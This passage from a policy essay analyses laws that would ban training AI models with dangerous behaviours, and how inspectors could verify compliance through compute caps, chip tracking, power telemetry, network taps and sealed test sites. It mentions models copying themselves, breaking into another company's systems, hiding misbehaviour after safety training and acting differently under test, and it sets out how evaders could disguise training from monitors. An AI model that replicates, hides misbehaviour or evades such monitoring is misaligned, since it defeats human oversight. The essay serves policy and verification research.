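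The European Union addressed the same behavior by regulating the market. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, adds two kinds of AI system to the bans in Article 5: those that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Like the rest of Article 5, the ban restricts supply and use. The preamble states that it should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, and allows red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, where national law permits it.

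A provider breaches the EU rule if it intends its system to generate the material. It also breaches the rule if this outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. A person or business using the system breaches the rule only by using it to generate the material. The prohibition applies from December 2, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

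The British and European rules therefore apply to different people. Under section 72, a man who trains a model at home on abuse images commits the offense as soon as he adapts it. The EU rule covers him only once he uses the model or supplies it to someone, though other criminal laws may apply earlier. A large company that sells a general image generator with weak filters probably commits no offense under section 72, because it did not build the generator for abuse, but it could well breach the EU rule. The EU rule may also change how companies train their models, since its suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data and teaching models to refuse.

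### What "knowingly" would have meant in Tennessee

In December 2025 a Tennessee senator filed a training ban for a much wider set of behaviors. As introduced, *Senate Bill 1493* would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide or homicide, providing emotional support through open-ended conversations, acting as a companion, and simulating a human being. The crime would have been a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder. Victims could also have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages, and a court could have ordered the system shut down until the developer retrained it.

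"Knowingly" could apply to the training or to its result. Every developer knows that it is training a model, but few know in advance that the model will encourage someone to kill himself. If the developer had to know the result, the bill would have covered the less harmful behaviors better than the worst ones. The felony would have applied to a company that deliberately trains and sells AI companions, but not to one whose general chatbot encourages a suicide that nobody at the company intended or expected.

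A state research body, the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), described the bill more broadly. Its *Research Plan* (2026) refers to knowingly training an AI "in such a way as might cause" one of several harms. On that reading, nearly every chatbot developer would be at risk of prosecution, since almost any chatbot might encourage self-harm in some conversation. A criminal law should not leave a jury to choose between such different meanings.

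The bill's exceptions were also faulty. Its definition of a chatbot excluded customer service bots and some video game characters, but the felony applied to artificial intelligence in general, which the bill defined separately and very broadly. Read literally, the exceptions protected nobody, and a studio that trained a game character to speak and move like a person would have committed the felony by training AI to simulate a human being.

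On April 23, 2026, both chambers passed an amended version without the felony, and the governor signed it on May 22. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*, a page that tracks the bill, the enacted law requires the commission to study AI and report by January 31, 2027. TACIR notes that a second bill, which would have stopped companies from offering minors a chatbot that could encourage self-harm or crime, also became a study. Lawmakers therefore put off a release ban as well as a training ban. The commission's plan identifies the difficulty with both, which is that even developers don't always know how a chatbot will respond to a given prompt.

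| Law | Acts it covers | What makes a developer liable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Making or adapting the model for use in creating abuse images | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| EU, Article 5 as amended | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | Intending the output, or failing to guard against a foreseeable one | Applies from December 2, 2026 |
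| Tennessee, as introduced | Training | "Knowingly" training for a listed behavior | Replaced by a study |

A ban modeled on section 72 could make it an offense to train or adapt a model for use in copying itself onto other people's computers. That would cover a criminal who builds an AI worm, but not the case that worries safety researchers most, a coding assistant that replicates because of something nobody noticed in its training. A ban based on purpose would probably not have covered the models that broke into Hugging Face either, since nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

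A drafter could extend the clause to developers who have good reason to expect the behavior, for instance because a smaller trial run showed it. The ban would then cover recklessness as well as malice. But a company that ran no trials and made no forecasts would have less reason to expect the behavior, so it would be safer from prosecution than a careful competitor.

### A duty to stop once the behavior appears

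A second kind of clause requires no prediction. It might read: "If a model shows a listed behavior under the conditions in the schedule, at any time during or after training, the developer must stop training and using it within 24 hours, notify the regulator, and delete all weights that show the behavior." A developer that unknowingly makes such a model breaks this rule only if it fails to take these steps.

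A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), already includes a similar power. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Under Article IV, an international technical body could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The body would decide what was worrisome and when it was safe to resume. This power is flexible, but it would not let developers check their own compliance in advance, as a schedule of tests would.

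The weakness of periodic testing is delay. If a developer tests its model once a week, the model could have the behavior for almost a week before anyone finds out. Because abilities can appear abruptly, a clean result is only modest reassurance about the model a few days later. This delay may be tolerable if the model gives dangerous advice to a few employees, but weekly testing is a poor defense against a model that copies itself, since deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.

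The clause should also specify which snapshots the company must delete. Developers save snapshots throughout training, and the earlier ones may not show the behavior. If the clause covered them all, the company could lose a pretraining run worth hundreds of millions of dollars over a fault that appeared in the last week of post-training. It makes more sense to let the company return to the last snapshot that doesn't show the behavior and try again with different data.

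Companies would prefer to keep the faulty model and train the behavior away. That is sometimes fine, but Chen and colleagues point out that repeated safety training can fit a model to the particular tests it failed, and may even teach the model to hide its misbehavior. If the clause allows retraining, the regulator should therefore retest the model with new tests that the developer has not seen.

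The objection that a training ban rewards developers for not looking applies here too, and a simple calculation shows how strong the incentive is. Let *D* be what the developer loses by stopping and deleting, *q* the chance that someone else eventually discovers the behavior if the developer doesn't test for it, and *F* the fine for having failed to test. If the model has the behavior, looking costs *D*, and not looking costs *q*(*D* + *F*) on average. Looking is cheaper only if

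*F* > *D*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Suppose deletion would cost $300 million. The fine then has to exceed $1.2 billion if the chance of outside discovery is 20%, or $300 million if the chance is 50%. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's amended RAISE Act is $1 million. The calculation leaves out the developer's other reasons for testing, such as avoiding lawsuits, protecting its reputation and keeping its own computers safe. Companies do look for dangerous behavior without any law requiring it, but they currently don't have to delete a model if they find any.

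Mandatory testing is the most direct response. The law can require particular tests at fixed points in a training run, by outsiders if necessary, and make skipping one an offense in itself. A regulator can prove that offense from the developer's records without knowing how the model behaves. In the formula, mandatory testing raises *q*, because the required tests find much of what the developer might have preferred not to know. But a company could meet the requirement with a few half-hearted prompts, so the schedule has to set a minimum effort, as it does for a release ban.

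Another reply is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish a developer that reports the behavior promptly and stops. The British experience with abuse images supports this, since the threat of prosecution there had discouraged tests that would have made models safer. But immunity from fines doesn't reduce the larger cost, *D*. Letting the developer go back to a clean snapshot can. If that cuts *D* from $300 million to $30 million, the fine needed at a 20% chance of discovery falls from $1.2 billion to $120 million.

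The safe harbor should have limits. Otherwise, a developer could repeatedly train a forbidden model, report it each time without penalty, and learn a little more about how to build it. One possible limit is to withdraw protection from a developer that reuses a training recipe it knows produces the behavior. Researchers who create misbehaving models on purpose, as Chen and colleagues did, would need a separate license.

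### A cap on the size of a run

Before a training run starts, a developer always knows roughly how much computing it will take. The MIRI draft bases its main prohibition on this amount, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

| Computing used | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
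| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its training code, give the technical body supervised access to all its data, and estimate the total computing the run would use. Before the run began, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but either government could veto an exemption.

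Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They instead cap training compute, an imperfect measure of danger, and set the cap low, at 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for error. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

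The cap has considerable advantages for enforcement. A company can use simple arithmetic to check whether a run is lawful, and nobody has to argue about its purpose or choose a test. Large runs also need many chips, which inspectors would track. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the most that the draft would allow outside monitored sites, would take about a week at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

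But the cap prohibits many harmless models. A company that wanted to use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better translation system would need an exemption, even if the system could only translate. Scher and colleagues accept such losses because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. A lawmaker concerned with a short list of behaviors would find them much harder to justify.

The cap also misses small adaptations of existing models. The fine-tuning that changed models' behavior in *Alignment Forecasting* used datasets of about 1,000 examples. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each of a model's parameters (its individual weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the 1,000 examples average 500 tokens each, one pass through the data takes

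6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^5) = 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

That is about 30,000 times less than the draft's threshold for monitoring. Someone could take an open-weight model that predates the agreement, train it to copy itself, and remain far below every threshold in the table. The draft acknowledges that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public, and aims only to prevent large modifications. This is a smaller problem for MIRI's purpose, since a tiny fine-tuning run is unlikely to turn today's models into a superintelligence, but it is serious for a ban on self-replication, because a little fine-tuning may be enough to make an existing model attempt it.

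A fixed cap also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer in four years could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is barely enough to require a report. Progress can come in jumps, too. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the necessary computing about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

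The draft has two remedies for this. The technical body could lower the thresholds, immediately if there were a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. The draft would also prohibit research that makes advanced AI training more efficient, which extends the ban from building certain models to studying how to build them. Supporters call this second remedy regrettable but necessary. A research ban would be hard to defend in a law against four or five listed behaviors, many of which a developer can already produce with public methods.

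A size threshold is better used to decide who has to test. A law could require every developer who trains a model with more than 10^22 FLOP to run the scheduled tests and stop training if the behavior appears, while a purpose offense would cover anyone who deliberately builds a forbidden model at any scale. The translation company could then train its model, and the person who taught an old model to replicate itself would be committing a crime.

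It would still miss some accidents. A small firm might fine-tune an open-weight model on a thousand ordinary customer conversations, using far too little computing power to trigger a test. Chen and colleagues found that even chat data that had passed OpenAI's moderation filter could make models choose more misaligned answers on a multiple-choice test, although the effect on open-ended behavior was unclear. Requiring formal tests after every fine-tuning run of this size would burden a great many people for a small chance of finding anything. Requiring a test before the firm gives the model access to outside networks or sells it to customers would be more practical.

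## How a training ban can be checked

An inspector checking a training ban has to find out whether a developer trained a model and whether that model shows the forbidden behavior. These questions require different evidence. For example, a power meter can help show that thousands of chips spent three months on training, but not whether the finished model copies itself onto other computers. Researchers have mostly proposed methods for detecting the training.

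Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report from the research organization RAND, divide the inspector's job into four checks:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- The declared models, data and code meet the rules.
- Known data centers did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large hidden data center.

Only the check that models meet the rules tests their behavior, and inspectors need access to the model to carry it out. A developer that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so careful monitoring of computing does not make up for poor tests of behavior.

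The RAND report covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. That scope suits a cap on large training runs, but it leaves a serious gap in a ban on training models with a dangerous behavior, because it misses smaller or shorter runs.

### Large runs and small adaptations

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 145,000 chips then takes

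5 × 10^26 / (145,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.6 million seconds,

or about 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the site draws roughly 200 megawatts, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. A site of that size is hard to hide.

Adapting an existing model with a thousandth of that computing would take about 145 chips for the same 100 days and draw about 200 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use electricity on a similar scale. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that 100 high-end chips fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

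Many adaptations are far smaller. The 1,000-example fine-tuning run from the earlier calculation needs only about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which at this speed is under 13 minutes' work for one chip. (In practice the developer would spread the model over several chips to fit it in memory, and finish sooner.)

A training run small enough to be done outside a large data center may add a forbidden behavior, so even perfect monitoring of the world's large data centers could not enforce a behavior ban by itself.

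Monitoring large runs would still help, since a small run has to start from an existing model and inherits most of its abilities. If developers keep their strongest weights secure, a person with 145 chips has to start from a weaker model. Securing weights doesn't restrict the use of models that are already public.

### What the methods can detect

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey for MIRI, covers much the same methods as the RAND report. The table compares the main methods.

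| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What a rival could learn | Whether it separates training from running a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large sites | In use | Where sites are and how big | No |
| Chip registers | Missing or moved chips | Partly ready | How many chips each owner has, and where | No |
| Security features built into chips | Which code and data a chip used | Early versions on sale, probably not secure against a state | Little, unless the security fails | Yes |
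| Network taps | Data moving between chips or out of a site | Designs | Coded records, if the device works as intended | Yes, with further analysis |
| Power sensors | Patterns and amounts of computing | Laboratory tests | Some details of the workload | Usually, in tests |
| Re-running samples | False declarations | Research; needs a site both sides trust | Weights, data and code, if they escape the site | Yes, for declared work |
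| Inspectors | Chips, wiring, broken seals | Ready | Layout and equipment | Only with instruments or records |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know about | Ready | Anything staff reveal | Yes, if staff know |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially anything | In use | Potentially anything | Sometimes |

These judgments are based on public research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that secret hardware-level work by companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

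### Finding the chips

Satellites find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognized every test site above 10 megawatts and none below. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, 10 megawatts supports about 7,000 chips, which could perform 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 25 times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so satellites alone could not enforce that limit, even against a developer that wasn't hiding. But the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

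Electricity records can narrow the search if the local utility shares them, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital. Images and electricity records also can't show what the chips are doing.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many smaller sites. Chip production is also unusually concentrated in a few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and later check random samples to see whether chips are where their owners say.

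Existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is almost seven times as many as the 145,000-chip run needs. A register missing that many chips cannot rule out a large secret project, though the chips may be spread across thousands of harmless places.

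Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also check a chip's location remotely by sending it signals from several known places and timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away it can be. This works only if the owner cannot extract the secret key that identifies the chip. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks on chips' locations, users and uses that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They suggest that the same checks could later help monitor an international agreement.

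A complete register would make mid-sized adaptations harder. The job that takes 145 chips 100 days would take about two and a half years on the 16 chips that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. But those 16 chips could finish the 1,000-example adaptation in under a minute.

### Telling training from ordinary running

When a model answers a question, data passes forward through it once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Training also produces a recognizable pattern in a chip's power use.

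In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for such patterns in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when someone trying to hide training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used a disguise that the new version had not been trained on.

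The readings do not reveal weights or training data, which makes them attractive for checking a rival. But the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the periods in which no training took place. At a site with 100,000 chips used only to answer customers' questions, it would flag about 3,000 chips at any moment, so an inspector would have to look for alarms that persist or cluster. The operator could also falsify the readings, because its own software reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume the use of protected hardware that nobody has built yet.

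*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements of timing and memory that do not rely on the manufacturer's counters. An inspector can avoid the operator's software entirely by attaching a sensor to the power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200 chip, sampling the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

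The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect was a small adaptation of a model mixed with the ordinary running of models. Their classifier caught 48% to 88% of these cases when it had trained only on other disguises. A rule designed for this disguise raised the figure to at least 98%, but a real evader might use a method that no rule covers. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. That would be very expensive for a run on 145,000 chips, but someone planning to use 145 chips could make up for even the largest slowdown by using about 470.

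Being able to tell training from running is also more useful under some rules than others. Scher and colleagues' treaty bans large training runs, so detecting one at a monitored site is strong evidence of a breach. Under a ban on self-replicating models, training is normally lawful. An inspector who detects training can still catch a developer who failed to declare a run, but training alone doesn't show that a developer is breaking the ban, because honest developers may also train models all day.

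### Accounting for a site's computing

An inspector could instead try to account for all the computing at a site. If the declared work explains nearly all the electricity used, little should be left over for secret work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how well this works when the operator is trying to hide some of the computing from the meter.

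The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies. The inspector has to accept a total that would be reasonable if the declared work was expensive. If the operator did that work cheaply, it can spend the difference on something else. The hidden operations therefore number at most

[(*r*₁ − *r*₀)*C* + *E*] / *h*.

Here *C* is the number of declared operations, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest energy each could have used, *E* is the uncertainty about the site's other power use, and *h* is the lowest energy a hidden operation could use. On an Nvidia A100 chip, *r*₁ was 2.19 picojoules, *r*₀ was 1.10 and *h* was 0.51. The difference between *r*₁ and *r*₀, 1.09 picojoules, is enough energy for about two hidden operations per declared operation.

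Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free. With both constraints, the upper limit on hidden work was 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. An operator might not be able to reach this limit, but Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity without using extra energy.

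With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. This is a great improvement and probably enough to rule out a second frontier run at the same site. But 5.9% of a 145,000-chip site is still the computing power of about 8,600 chips, nearly 60 times what the adaptation needs. This estimate is rough because it scales up from a single chip, but meters would have to improve a great deal to rule out the adaptation.

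Network taps record data instead of power. The most informative kind would sit between individual chips, but Baker and colleagues say this would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast links with each other but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry text but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would separate large-scale training from running models without anyone inspecting the code. The 128 chips could still complete the 145-chip adaptation by themselves in about 113 days.

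*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data center and the outside world. A device would compute a hash of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. Later the inspector could pick hashes at random and have the developer send the matching data to a secure site for checking. Checking 3,200 random records would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if the developer had misreported one in 1,000.

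The design uses passive optical splitters so that the developer can see exactly what the inspector receives. It would make the results of secret training harder to get out of the building, but it would not stop the training. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They explicitly leave aside whether the declared work follows the rules.

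### Repeating the work

An inspector can check a declaration directly by repeating part of the work. The developer hands over its training code, data and snapshots of the weights. The inspector picks a snapshot, runs the next stretch of training on separate chips, and sees whether the result approximately matches the developer's next snapshot. If the developer declared that it was only running a model, the inspector can send some of the same requests through the declared weights and compare the answers.

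Suppose the inspector divides the 100-day run into 10,000 pieces of about 14 minutes, and 1% of them are false. Checking 300 random pieces gives a 95% chance of including a false one. Repeating those pieces, which make up 3% of the run, would take a trusted site with 5,000 chips about 87 days. Shorter pieces would reduce the computing needed for the check, but the developer would have to save more snapshots. A dishonest developer might also invent records that pass the check without doing the work. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

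A successful check confirms the training recipe, but it is hard to predict a model's behavior from its recipe. The check is more useful to a behavior ban because it can link a particular set of weights to a particular training run. The inspector then has a model to test and some assurance about where it came from.

The chips themselves could provide the same assurance. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could make each chip sign a record of the code, data and weights it used. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what chips do, and it is one of the few methods that might cover small-scale use.

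But the inspector has to trust the chip, and American and Chinese inspectors may not trust each other's designs. Hardware security also has a mixed record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. A hardware flaw may be impossible to fix after the chip is made, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

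### People who know

Inspectors on site can count chips, check seals and compare a building with its plans, but they need instruments, records or access to the code to tell whether a rack is training a model. They may also see equipment that the host would rather keep secret, although escorts can limit this.

Most of the technology in Scher and Thiergart's survey isn't ready, but they think more physical access could often substitute for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for extensive physical access. It allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member state, with no right of refusal (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), though no member has ever requested one.

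Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about a model's behavior. An engineer who saw a model copy itself to another server can report it, whereas a power meter would show only that the server was busy. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for informants and their families might also help.

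A breach of a training ban is much more likely to be reported when many people know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 95% with 300 people and 5% with five. A small adaptation might need only five people, and large runs may also need fewer as AI takes over more engineering work.

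Inspectors could also interview staff about a narrow list of topics agreed in advance. Staff who lie may contradict one another, though a well-prepared group might not. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but because governments could abuse the technology, they do not recommend developing it.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret training runs without the other side's consent, for example by intercepting messages, recruiting someone involved or tracing payments for chips. But a government that shows this evidence to other countries may expose the source. States also have good reason to fear that a rival's spies will steal their models while looking for violations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight chips.

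### Testing a model that nobody has released

An inspector has to run a model to find out how it behaves. A domestic regulator can order the developer to make the model available for testing. A rival state needs an arrangement that lets its inspectors test the model without getting a copy of the weights, which would let that state use the model itself.

Inspectors could test a model on the developer's own chips using confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Both sides would first examine the testing program. The developer would then supply the encrypted weights and the inspector the encrypted test questions, and the chip would release only the agreed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. Baker and colleagues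 doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

A separate test site would avoid relying on the developer's chips. Baker and colleagues describe a site where the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers and the developer controls the space around them. The developer could block radio signals, watch every cable and search people as they leave. Neither side would have to trust the other's equipment completely.

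The developer could also limit how much information leaves the site. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a trillion bytes at one byte each. A report on 3,000 trials might need a few million bytes, and a pass-or-fail result needs one bit. A strict limit would therefore protect the weights well. It would be less effective for trade secrets, since an inspector might describe a valuable training method in a few sentences. Showing the developer the test questions would reassure it that they were not designed to extract secrets, but the developer could then train the model to pass them.

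For a self-replication ban, the site would need several connected computers so that the model had somewhere to copy itself, but no connection to the outside. The inspector would give the model ordinary work on this network and count how often it made a working copy. The sampling arithmetic for a release ban applies here too. Unlike a paying customer, an inspector with the weights can also remove filters, examine the model's internal states and check whether a little more training would bring the behavior out.

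A sealed test site may look artificial to a model, so evaluation awareness remains a problem. Recordings of real work supplied by the developer would make the tests more natural, but the inspector would need to be confident that the developer hadn't chosen only harmless examples. Scher treats the test results as reasons for further investigation, not as conclusive evidence.

Next, the inspector has to confirm that the developer is using the model that passed. At the test site, the inspector can compute a hash of the weights. Chips in the developer's data center would later have to produce proof that they had loaded weights with the same hash. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so this check could reveal an adaptation far too small to notice from power use. The hash must also cover any add-on files, standing instructions and software tools, since these can change what the model does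 without changing the main weights.

If chips can't provide that proof securely, the inspector could use records from a network tap. The inspector would choose some of the recorded requests, run them through the tested weights, and compare the answers with those the developer's model gave. Small differences in how chips carry out calculations can make the same weights give different answers, so the comparison needs some tolerance. That tolerance could also let a slightly altered model pass.

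Frequent updates would make either method burdensome. A developer may change an internal model every day, and each change produces a new hash even if it doesn't affect the listed behavior. Testing every version for weeks would nearly halt development. The agreement could let inspectors run a short test after small changes and a full test before the developer gives the model more computing power or new tools.

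The inspector also needs to know which models exist. A developer could present a well-behaved model for testing and keep another elsewhere. An inspector can look for the second model by accounting for the site's computing, but a small adaptation uses so little that it falls within the margin of error. Scher considers letting monitored chips run only approved models, which would make a secret model harder to use even if nobody had detected its training. He acknowledges that copy protection for digital media, the closest precedent, has a poor record. The restriction also wouldn't apply to chips that inspectors hadn't found.

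## Rules for models that are built but not released

A government may doubt that it can verify compliance with a training ban and think that a release ban would come too late. It can instead leave training legal and regulate what developers do with their models internally. A company could then legally train a self-copying model, but it might have to assess the danger before its staff used the model, report incidents, allow outside monitoring, or avoid using the model for some kinds of work.

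California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for models that are built but not released. In autumn 2026, the leading American developers also made voluntary promises, some of which go further than the law.

### Legal duties on internal use

Most duties under California's SB 53 begin when a developer gives others access to a model, but Kwon and Casper list a few that apply earlier. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must review those assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Each quarter they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious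 injury, and they must note whether the incident involved internal use.

New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions as California's act, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most incidents. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, which California does not. Its duties begin in January 2027, so as of December 2026, only California's act is in force of the two.

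Neither act defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its output. Suppose a developer gives a new model to 50 of its 5,000 employees on Monday and to everyone else on Friday, and a month later the model is writing most of the company's code. Lawyers could argue that extensive use began on any of those three dates.

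SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which the RAISE Act does not do, and requires an anonymous channel for their concerns. But these provisions apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees a model copy itself to another server might not qualify.

The EU AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", which probably includes a developer running its own system in the EU. The act has two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it no longer applies once staff use the system for real work. The other covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption protects models that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave,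 but not a model that speeds up commercial product development, a boundary nobody has tested yet.

The act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, refer only to placing a model on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the act's preamble, a model also counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent would normally meet this test, since the developer has connected the model to tools and servers.

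Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they choose their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. They must give the regulator a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect the regulator to receive mainly a general description of the company's procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. It is unclear how this fits with recital 97, which seems to require detailed reports on many internal models too. European regulators could settle the point by issuing guidance.

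The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not it had released a model. But the bill bans only release, so Kwon and Casper think officials would have no way to enforce that requirement against a company that didn't release its model. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

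| Law | Internal use it covers | What the regulator learns | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk assessments for internal use, with a review before "extensive" use | Quarterly summaries and incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a register of developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Putting a system into service for the company's own use | General procedures and serious incidents | In force |
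| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Development for interstate or foreign commerce | Code, data and weights on request | Proposed |

### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these laws into three gaps, which concern scope, timing and information. The arguments over "extensively" and "scientific research" arise from unclear scope.

The timing gap arises because the laws require developers to assess a model at particular moments, while a developer can change an internal model every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on its own code and connecting it to more tools. Each change may look minor, and under all these laws the company largely decides which changes matter. The company can also turn one assessed model into several variants for different teams. There may be no single day when a model clearly moves from experiment to daily use.

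Quarterly summaries help only a little. Suppose a developer reports every 13 weeks and uses a new model internally for six weeks before releasing it. If the start date is random, there is a 7 in 13 chance (about 54%) that all six weeks fall between two summaries, in which case the state would hear about the internal use only after it had ended.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on a model's role, such as whether it does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive systems. This is sensible, but the regulator would depend on the company's own account of these facts. Kwon and Casper also discuss limiting the total computing used to run the model, which is easier to verify.

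Such a limit could miss a small group of employees using a model to design the next one. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If 5,000 employees each use 10 million tokens a day on a trillion-parameter model, they use roughly 10^23 FLOP a day and would reach a limit of 10^24 in ten days. Ten employees using the model at the same rate would take almost 14 years.

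A regulator needs facts about a company's models to show that the law covers the company, but it can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officials could ask for a model's weights, but they would first need to know that the company and the model existed. A company could ignore its duty to take part for years unless an employee talked or the company released the model.

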